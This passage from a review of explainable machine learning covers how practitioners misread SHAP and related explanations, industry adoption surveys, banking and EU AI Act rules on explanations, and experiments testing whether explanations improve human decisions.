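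Later studies have found related mistakes in other groups. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, cite work by Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of feature importance did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. Xuan and colleagues' own interviews with nine people suggest how the errors arise. Each person saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and an ICE plot for a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. They generally understood the information shown, but when an explanation didn't answer a question, they often failed to notice and made up an assumption that let them answer it. For example, they took the shape of an ICE curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

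### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Oh defended using approximate explanations to generate hypotheses that scientists then test. Wang and colleagues accept this use of SHAP and object only to treating the explanation itself as a test of the hypothesis.

Their examples show how the two steps can work together. Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect restaurant survival, then used causal forests, a method for estimating the effects of interventions, to assess whether they did. Senoner and colleagues used SHAP to find how production settings were related to quality in semiconductor manufacturing, then validated their hypotheses in a real application. In both cases, the second step could have revealed misleading SHAP values.

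The simulations support this defence. SHAP's rankings were good on average, so a researcher who can test only a few features will usually do better by starting at the top of the list than by choosing at random. An occasional bad ranking wastes a test, which is much less harmful than a wrong medical guideline. However, a feature that matters may rank too low to be tested because the model used a close substitute for it.

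The defence fails when nobody carries out the second step. The business papers that Wang and colleagues criticised went straight from the explanation to advice for managers. Calling a result "hypothesis-generating" can also become a formality. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding deep in the brain, states that SHAP does not infer causality and that its interpretations are only hypotheses. But this caveat comes at the end of a passage headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", which also describes a diagram of hypothesised pathways to a poor outcome, so a hurried reader may take the results as causal.

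### Remedies

People who want to know about causes need a method that estimates them. *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of machine learning research on brain disorders, recommends causal machine learning. Researchers first draw a diagram of what they think affects what, define the effect they want to estimate, and examine the assumptions it requires. They then choose a model and check how robust the result is. In the smoking example, the diagram would have arrows from smoking to stained fingers and to lung damage, but none from the stains to the damage. Causal Shapley values also use such causal knowledge, but they explain a model, so the stains still get some credit if the model relies on them.

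In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, giving people more explanations did not reliably stop them from reading too much into a single one. Participants had a dashboard with further explanations and a chatbot that chose a suitable one for each question. They could get a correct answer to their next question and still keep their mistaken reading of the first chart.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot to correct the misreading. It detects when a question goes beyond the explanation on the screen, tells the user why that explanation can't answer it, and then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions for both feature importance and ICE plots.

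Explanation cards, which Günther and colleagues propose, put the same kind of information in writing. The provider of the model has to work out which conclusions are valid and list them next to the explanation. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It then gives the conditions:

- The advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant does not open a current account.
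- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 with no current account and savings below 100 marks get the same advice.

The card for SHAP gives a doctor charts of each feature's SHAP values for the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. For age, the software also varies the age of each of these patients and records how the model's prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge roughly how a different age would change the prediction. If they are far apart, as they would be for the model with 3a − 4ab, the card includes a warning against using the plot that way.

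Günther and colleagues also prove a result that connects the plots to the model. Suppose that, within the region, the SHAP value of each of the d features has an average variance of at most ε among points that share that feature's value. Then an additive model can match the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With 11 features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0121, which allows a typical error of 11 percentage points in a predicted risk.

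The cards move responsibility from the reader to the provider, who can examine the model. Günther and colleagues argue that this could help providers comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output. This requirement applies from December 2027 under the amended Act.

A card can reveal that an explanation is unstable, but it can't make that explanation useful. It also describes only the model, so a doctor who wants to know whether ageing itself raises the risk of heart disease still needs other evidence. Xuan and colleagues tested their chatbot on people, but the support for the cards so far comes from mathematics, worked examples and legal analysis. Since people often misread charts that came with a tutorial, providers should test whether applicants and doctors understand the cards before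 relying on them.

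## How far industry has adopted the methods, and for whom

Günther and colleagues designed their explanation cards for loan applicants and doctors, but when researchers first studied how companies use these methods, loan applicants seldom saw any explanation. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) and found that most explanations went to the engineers who had built the models.

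### Explanations for engineers

About 20 of the interviews were with data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped to find out why a model did badly on some inputs, to notice when new data drifted away from the training data, to give customers reasons for decisions, and to get models through internal audits. The other 30 or so people described what their organisations were already doing. Bhatt and colleagues list eight of these deployments:

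| What the model did | Explanation | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Assessed insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Flagged malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
| Planned cash distribution | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Detected smiles | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Judged the sentiment of text | Feature importance | Quality-assurance engineers |
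| Predicted access to Medicare | Counterfactuals | Engineers |
| Detected objects in images | Small changes that alter the output | Quality-assurance engineers |

The explanations went to engineers in five cases and to other staff in three. None on the list went to a borrower, a policyholder or a patient. Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactuals to inform people about decisions that affect them, but these too went to engineers.

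The interviews suggest several reasons. Organisations judged explanations by how well they matched their own experts' judgement, and the two often differed, sometimes because the model had learned an accidental pattern. An engineer can use such a mismatch to find a fault, but a company would rather not show it to a customer. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a customer waited, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and explanations risked revealing private data.

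Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said that senior management had pushed for them, and in some places they became a formality.

Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and about half were universities or other non-profits. They were probably more interested in explanations than the average company, so ordinary businesses may well have used them less.

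### Interviews since 2020

Researchers have since interviewed many more practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in industry work on responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and safety as well as explainability. Two of the studies date from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

Practitioners now know more about responsible AI, the work has become more routine, and toolkits and guidelines are in wider use. But practitioners often lack training and support from their employers, and the tools seldom fit the product they are working on. Some teams have begun to involve end users and outside experts, often with friction. The same obstacles affect work on fairness and privacy, so better explanation methods alone would not remove them.

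This literature mostly records what practitioners tell researchers. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 studies with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and only two used controlled experiments. Participants from the United States appear in 130 studies and participants from Asia in nine.

Three smaller interview studies deal with explanations directly. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. They often used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models, but typically devised tailored explanations for other people. Their recurring difficulties included communicating with non-technical people and the lack of a standard approach. One participant pointed out that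 a business leader still has to approve the decision, so even an internal explanation may need to make sense to someone who has not trained a model.

People who work with text seem less satisfied. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists, most of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Eleven (73%) reported low satisfaction with the methods they used. They wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, and the practitioners among them found it hard to judge whether an explanation was good. Dhaini and colleagues had approached 94 experts, and those who accepted may have had stronger opinions than those who did not.

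The most recent of the three studies found the least interest in explainability. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Seven of the nine personalised what readers saw, but even these usually put daily operations ahead of explaining their recommendations. One organisation had bought its recommender from an outside supplier.

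The exceptions were again for internal use. Some teams had built visualisations that helped engineers and journalists discuss how the recommender behaved. A news recommender affects people's lives less than a credit model does, so Kareem and colleagues' findings don't show whether lenders are equally indifferent.

The pattern from 2020 therefore still largely holds, although the internal audience now includes managers and journalists. AI laboratories' safety audits also fit it, since the people who examine the network usually work for its developer. But none of these studies measured what share of explanations reaches the public, so a modest increase since 2020 could have gone unnoticed.

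### A count from British finance

Interviews can't show how common a practice is. The best official count comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey that the Bank of England conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, following editions in 2019 and 2022. Of its 118 respondents, 50 were UK banks.

| Result | Share | Share of which firms |
|---|---|---|
| Already use AI | 75% | All respondents |
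| Use some explanation method | 81% | Those using AI |
| Use feature importance | 72% | Those using AI |
| Use SHAP | 64% | Those using AI |
| Have "complete understanding" of their AI | 34% | Those using or planning to use AI |
| Have only "partial understanding" | 46% | Those using or planning to use AI |

Nearly 60 regulated firms were therefore using SHAP in 2024, which is the strongest single piece of evidence that industry has adopted these methods.

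The 64% is a share of firms, and a firm can have many uses of AI. The typical respondent had nine, while large UK banks had a median of 39 and large international banks 49. A bank that computed SHAP values for only one of its 39 uses would count towards the 64%. The published figures also don't show who saw the explanations, whether anyone checked them, or whether they changed a decision.

Four in five firms explain their AI, but nearly half only partly understand it. According to the Bank of England, the main reason for this partial understanding is that firms buy models from other companies. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses in the survey, up from 17% in 2022. A bank that can send inputs to a supplier's model can compute SHAP values for it, but those values don't show what data the supplier trained it on or why the supplier designed it that way.

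Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most common type of model in the survey, at 32% of uses. It suits SHAP unusually well because software can calculate the credits exactly for trees. Another 17% of uses relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Dividing credit among the words of a prompt tells a bank much less about why such a model wrote a misleading summary. Banks have had two more years to adopt these models since the survey, so AI in finance is probably harder to explain today than the figures suggest.

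The 34% who reported complete understanding may be the more worrying group, because data scientists in the exercise by Kaur and colleagues rated their understanding of the charts highly but still missed most of the faults.

### What users think of the methods

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues covers some of what the count from British finance leaves out, including why people chose a method and whether it helped. These are the main answers from the 34 respondents, all of whom had used post hoc explanations:

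| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 10 | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting the method into their work | 13 | 38.2% |
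| Found the method at least moderately helpful | 26 | 76.5% |

At least seven of the 34 people found the methods helpful without knowing how to check the quality of the output, since 26 found them helpful and 15 did not know how to check. This can be reasonable, because a developer who follows an explanation to a mislabelled column has gained something even if the rest of the explanation is wrong. But an unchecked explanation is a poor basis for telling a patient why a model gave them a high risk score.

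Respondents who checked explanations most often compared them with expert knowledge (15 did), while 12 used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Bhatt and colleagues found the same reliance on experts in 2020. Relying on experts works when the expert is right and the model has learned what the expert knows. If the model has learned something false, a faithful explanation will look wrong to the expert, who may accept an unfaithful one instead.

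The intended audience had broadened somewhat. Of the respondents, 21 intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields, and ten for non-experts. Respondents could choose more than one audience, and an intended audience may never see the explanation. Only three people mentioned complying with regulations as a goal.

These answers come from only 34 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share who find the methods helpful could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 88%, and the share who can't check quality from 29% to 61%. They were not a random sample, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also caution that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

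A larger problem is that twenty-four of the respondents worked at universities and only six in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues refer to "practitioners" when they report several of the results, which could mislead readers who take the word to mean people in companies. The survey is better evidence about researchers who apply explanation methods than about banks or hospitals.

Moshkovitz and colleagues left out of the main results nine other people who had used only interpretable models. Seven of the nine said the approach had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. Rudin would expect this difference, but with only nine people it could easily be due to chance.

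In one sample, 76.5% found the methods helpful, while 73% of another had low satisfaction with them. The two groups answered different questions, and a method can help with a project and still disappoint the person using it. Everyone in the second group also worked with text, where explanations are harder to produce and check than they are for a table with 11 columns. Neither percentage should be quoted as the view of practitioners in general.

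### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation could require companies to give customers explanations that now stay within engineering teams. The clearest example, which predates SHAP, is the requirement that US lenders give accurate principal reasons when they refuse credit. SHAP looks ideal for this because it produces a ranked list of factors for each applicant.

Whether the list is the right one depends on the comparison behind it. Official guidance accepts a comparison with all applicants, or with those who only just passed. Suppose a scorecard adds points for income to points for payment history, and these are the scores:

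| | Income | Payment history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Because the scorecard is additive, SHAP measures exactly how far the applicant falls short of the reference group on each factor. Compared with all applicants, the shortfall is 30 points on income and 20 on payment history, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who only just passed, it is 10 points on income and 15 on payment history, so payment history becomes the main reason.

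A lender can therefore use SHAP for these notices if it chooses the reference group deliberately and uses it consistently. A reference group chosen for convenience may not give either of the comparisons in the guidance. Analysts often use a sample of the training data, which in lending may consist mainly of people who received loans, because the lender never learns whether other applicants would have repaid.

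Ordinary SHAP is a better choice than conditional SHAP, because the conditional version could lead a lender to name a feature that its model never used.

Both versions can rank a reason too low when its effect is split across several features. If five measures of recent borrowing each lower an applicant's score by 4 points and income lowers it by 10, income tops the list, even though recent borrowing lowered the score by 20 points in total. The Wells Fargo procedure avoids this by grouping related features first.

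So SHAP output can meet the requirement, but only after someone has made several choices that can't be left to the software. The requirement is also narrower than many applicants would like, because a principal reason has to explain a refusal but not what would lead to an approval.

### US bank supervision since April 2026

The credit rules concern what a lender tells its customers. Supervisors also want banks to understand their own models. For 15 years the main American guidance on this was SR 11-7, which covered "model risk", the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. Data scientists in finance told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted explanations partly to pass the internal audits that such rules required.

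On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main parts of validation, in which validators assess whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it as conditions change. Explanation methods are part of assessing the design. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that other checks may be more practical, such as "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models.

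SHAP values could serve as such a measure, but there is no standard for them to meet. The agencies don't specify a method, a level of faithfulness or an audience. A bank could also choose the other example and compare its model with a simpler one.

The guidance isn't binding either. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

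The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, in the agencies' words, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a gradient-boosted credit model, but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions or an agent that carries out tasks for staff. Banks are supposed to use their existing risk management to decide what controls such systems need. The exclusion is understandable, but it leaves banks with the least guidance on the systems for which SHAP is also least informative.

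*Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced plans for a public request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It also withdrew a 1997 bulletin for examiners on credit scoring models. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, because that duty comes from law, not supervisory guidance.

Models from outside suppliers are still covered. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the design, data and performance of a supplier's model, but accept that the supplier may not share its code. Many of the British firms with a "partial understanding" of their AI would find it difficult to understand a supplier's model this well.

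### A proposal to excuse some models

Supervisors elsewhere face the same problem. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed the rules in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The views are their own, not the institution's. They found that only a few national authorities had issued guidance on model risk. They examined guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the American documents that have since been replaced.

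Most of this guidance does not mention explainability, but other demands imply it. For example, a bank's board should understand its models well enough to challenge them. Supervisors also tell banks to take the most care over the riskiest models, and they treat complexity as a source of risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the irony that banks therefore face the most pressure to explain the models that are hardest to explain well.

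They regard SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as useful despite their familiar weaknesses, and suggest that banks may need several methods for complex models. Over half of the British firms using AI already had three or more methods. But a bank with three methods may get three different rankings of the features, and Krishna and colleagues found that many practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. A rule that required several methods would also need a rule for handling disagreement between them.

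Even the explanations that supervisors give as good examples can be unclear. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce one from international insurance supervisors, in which an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer can't tell whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium, or whose premium the insurer is comparing theirs with. SHAP provides both pieces of information, but the conversion to percentages removed them.

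The boldest proposal concerns models that fail the test. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could sometimes allow a model that isn't fully explainable, on three conditions:

- its performance is clearly and significantly better than that of simpler models
- it falls only a little short of the standard for explanations
- the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions.

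Supervisors would be stricter about models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold. They might permit complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a higher minimum for the capital requirement such a model can produce.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on a simpler one, a requirement similar to Rudin's weaker rule. Rudin doubts that complex models will usually perform better, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want a way for developers to use them when they do. The effect of their proposal, like that of Rudin's rules, would depend heavily on how large a difference in performance counted as significant.

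The proposal also implies that post hoc explanations cannot make every black box understandable, because otherwise nobody would need to be excused.

### The EU's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment.

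The organisation that uses the system must answer the request. The developer's task is to supply the information needed for the answer, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations from agentliability-eu.pages.dev. According to the guide, the right applies when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system's output. The GDPR's older provision on automated decisions covers only those made without a human. That difference could matter a great deal, because only 2% of AI uses in the British survey involved fully autonomous decisions, while 55% had some degree of automation.

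As the text is written, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though the start date is not entirely clear. The Act became generally applicable that day, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that amendments adopted in July did not change this date. The amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but they did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

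In practice it may have little force yet. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk and those that require developers to give their customers the necessary information. Another amended provision exempts high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, that would exempt every credit model now in use, and a bank that made no significant change to its model's design might never owe an explanation under the Act. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities get no permanent exemption, but they have until August 2030 to comply.

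A SHAP chart would meet only part of a request under Article 86. It can show which features moved a credit score away from a stated average, but not where the bank set its cut-off, whether a loan officer could overrule the score, or which of the bank's other rules the applicant failed. The bank would have to add those facts from its own records and put the whole answer in terms the applicant can follow. Practitioners told Habiba and colleagues that they found this last step difficult.

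## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation under Article 86 reaches the applicant after the decision. Organisations also show explanations to loan officers, fraud analysts and doctors before they decide, hoping to help them accept the model's good predictions and reject its bad ones. To test whether this works, researchers give one group of people a model's predictions and another group the same predictions with explanations, then compare the groups' accuracy and speed.

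Comparing people who have a model's predictions and explanations with people who have no model can't show whether the explanations help, because any improvement may come from the predictions alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, counted 87 such comparisons, of which 76 favoured AI, but explanations had both good and bad effects.

Accuracy alone can also hide a problem. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong predictions that a person goes along with. Under-reliance is the share of its right predictions that the person rejects. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer responds like this:

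| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 76 |

The explanation raises the accuracy of people's decisions by six points, but it also raises over-reliance from 50% to 80%. If the model's accuracy later fell to 50% and people kept the same habits, they would make 55 correct decisions out of 100 with explanations and about 62 without them.

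*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure of over-reliance. People decide once before they see the prediction and again afterwards, and they count as over-relying only if they were right at first, saw a wrong prediction and switched. This excludes people who would have made the same mistake unaided.

Ratings of trust and satisfaction can't replace these measures. The officer in the example might well trust the model more with explanations, and that trust would be justified for 72 applications and misplaced for 16. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the diagnoses were no more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. The same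 caution applies to practitioners' reports to Moshkovitz and colleagues that explanations had helped them.

### Readable models and unusual apartments

Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on people being able to use what they read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box.

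People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely.

One experiment measured this with the "weight of advice". If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the person's final estimate, then

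weight = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and revises their estimate to $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.25. The average weight people gave the prediction did not differ significantly between the simplest readable model and the eight-feature black box.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see that coefficient corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the last experiment they told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

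The participants were laypeople working with one model on one task. A readable model may still help someone who has time to study it, even if it doesn't help a person handling a single case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the bathroom problem themselves by reading the coefficients.

### Shapley values for fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a similar test for feature attribution. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, including real card payments, loan applications and pregnancies. For each case they saw the model's risk score and chose "risk" or "no risk". Most cases also came with short reasons, such as "Age value of 70 is high", and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. Some cases had no explanation, as a control.

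The charts used eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. The results for people are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to showing no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation. The last column is an automated faithfulness score.

| How the version fills in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Insertion score |
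|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| With averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| From real cases (ordinary SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| From real cases, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| From similar cases (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| From counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
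| From cases with a chosen range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

None of the versions significantly changed accuracy. For an analyst who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, estimated accuracy with one ranges from 75% (an odds ratio of 0.76) to 83% (1.19), depending on the version. These estimates are imprecise. The 83% could plausibly be anything from about 76% to 87%, so the audit doesn't rule out a useful gain from the best version. No version made people reliably faster, and a typical review took 16% longer with the version that uses zeros.

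Confidence rose more clearly, especially with averages, conditional SHAP and counterfactuals. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. That worry is reasonable, but they measured accuracy, time, confidence and clarity, not how often people accepted a wrong prediction.

### Why automated scores can miss what helps people

The insertion score measures how quickly the model's certainty recovers when the software removes all of a case's features and then restores them in the explanation's order of importance. The version that fills in features from cases with a chosen range of scores had the highest insertion score, 0.95, but people found it one of the most confusing. The version they found clearest had one of the two lowest insertion scores.

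Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then checked whether automated scores could predict people's ratings of individual cases, allowing for case difficulty and the person's experience. No standard score was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

Sparsity, the concentration of credit on a few features, even had a negative association with confidence. They measured it as

Σ|φᵢ| / √(Σφᵢ²)

This measure equals 1 if one feature gets all the credit and 2 if four features share it equally, so a lower value means a sparser explanation. Researchers often assume that sparser explanations are easier to understand. The mismatch may be partly because the screen always displayed four features, while the measure also includes the credit of features that the reader never saw.

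More generally, a faithful explanation may not help because it points to something the person has already noticed, as Moshkovitz and colleagues illustrated with a mammogram. They want a trial to validate a score before researchers rely on it. The audit found that these scores did not predict clarity or confidence, but it did not test whether they predict accuracy.

Simplified tasks with people can also mislead. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to use charts of feature importance to choose which of two models would predict Airbnb prices better. One group saw a placebo chart with random importances.

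| | Complete data | Data with many gaps or zeros | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% correct | 69.5% correct | 61.6% correct |
| Placebo | 49.5% correct | 60.2% correct | 54.8% correct |

The 69.5% is almost 20 points above guessing, but only about nine above the placebo result. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people who saw random charts chose the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right answer in six of ten cases. They found no evidence that showing fewer features helped people choose, although people in the apartment experiments could more easily predict the output of a readable model when it had fewer features. Being able to predict a model's output may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone can judge the model.

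### Doctors with a biased model

Explanations would be most valuable when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some descriptions came with predictions from a standard model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

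| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but not nearly enough to make the biased model safe.

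The explanations did reveal the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. LIME exposed a similar fault in the newsgroup classifier, but the reader was looking for one. A clinician is trying to diagnose a patient, and may take a highlighted bone as a sign that the model has detected something subtle.

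### Where explanations helped

The strongest positive result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards with help from a model's quality score. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty boards (or diseased lungs) that people caught and the share of sound ones they passed.

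| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Workers: right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Workers: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Neither group took longer with heatmaps. The heatmaps produced large gains for experienced people doing realistic work, and in the factory they reduced both kinds of misplaced reliance. One likely reason is that a worker can check a heatmap in seconds by looking at the highlighted part of the board, whereas a fraud analyst given a bar chart of Shapley values has nothing comparable to look at.

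Most of the improvement, however, came from people agreeing more often with a model that was nearly always right. Judging from the accuracy figures, the model was wrong on only about five images in each experiment. With heatmaps, a typical worker accepted about ten more correct predictions and overruled about 0.5 more wrong ones. The radiologists became slightly worse at catching the model's mistakes. Senoner and colleagues had not told participants how accurate the model was, and telling them might have produced some of the same gain.

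More recent evidence from dermatology is also positive. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with plain predictions and 82.7% when the system also named the features behind its diagnosis and marked them on the image. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, on images they had already diagnosed in the first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

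Other positive results are harder to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI would therefore have raised their accuracy, and the study could not have detected over-reliance.

Doctors can also gain from a model without gaining from its explanations. In one study covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The additional gain from the saliency maps was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

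### What explanations add on average

Few explainability papers include a study with people, but enough experiments on human decisions now exist to analyze together. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

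People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The AI's explanations made no significant difference. *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies that also found no significant difference. Explanations were more effective for text than for tables, which is discouraging for SHAP because people use it mostly on tables.

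Vaccaro and colleagues found that it mattered more whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one of the experiments they discuss, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

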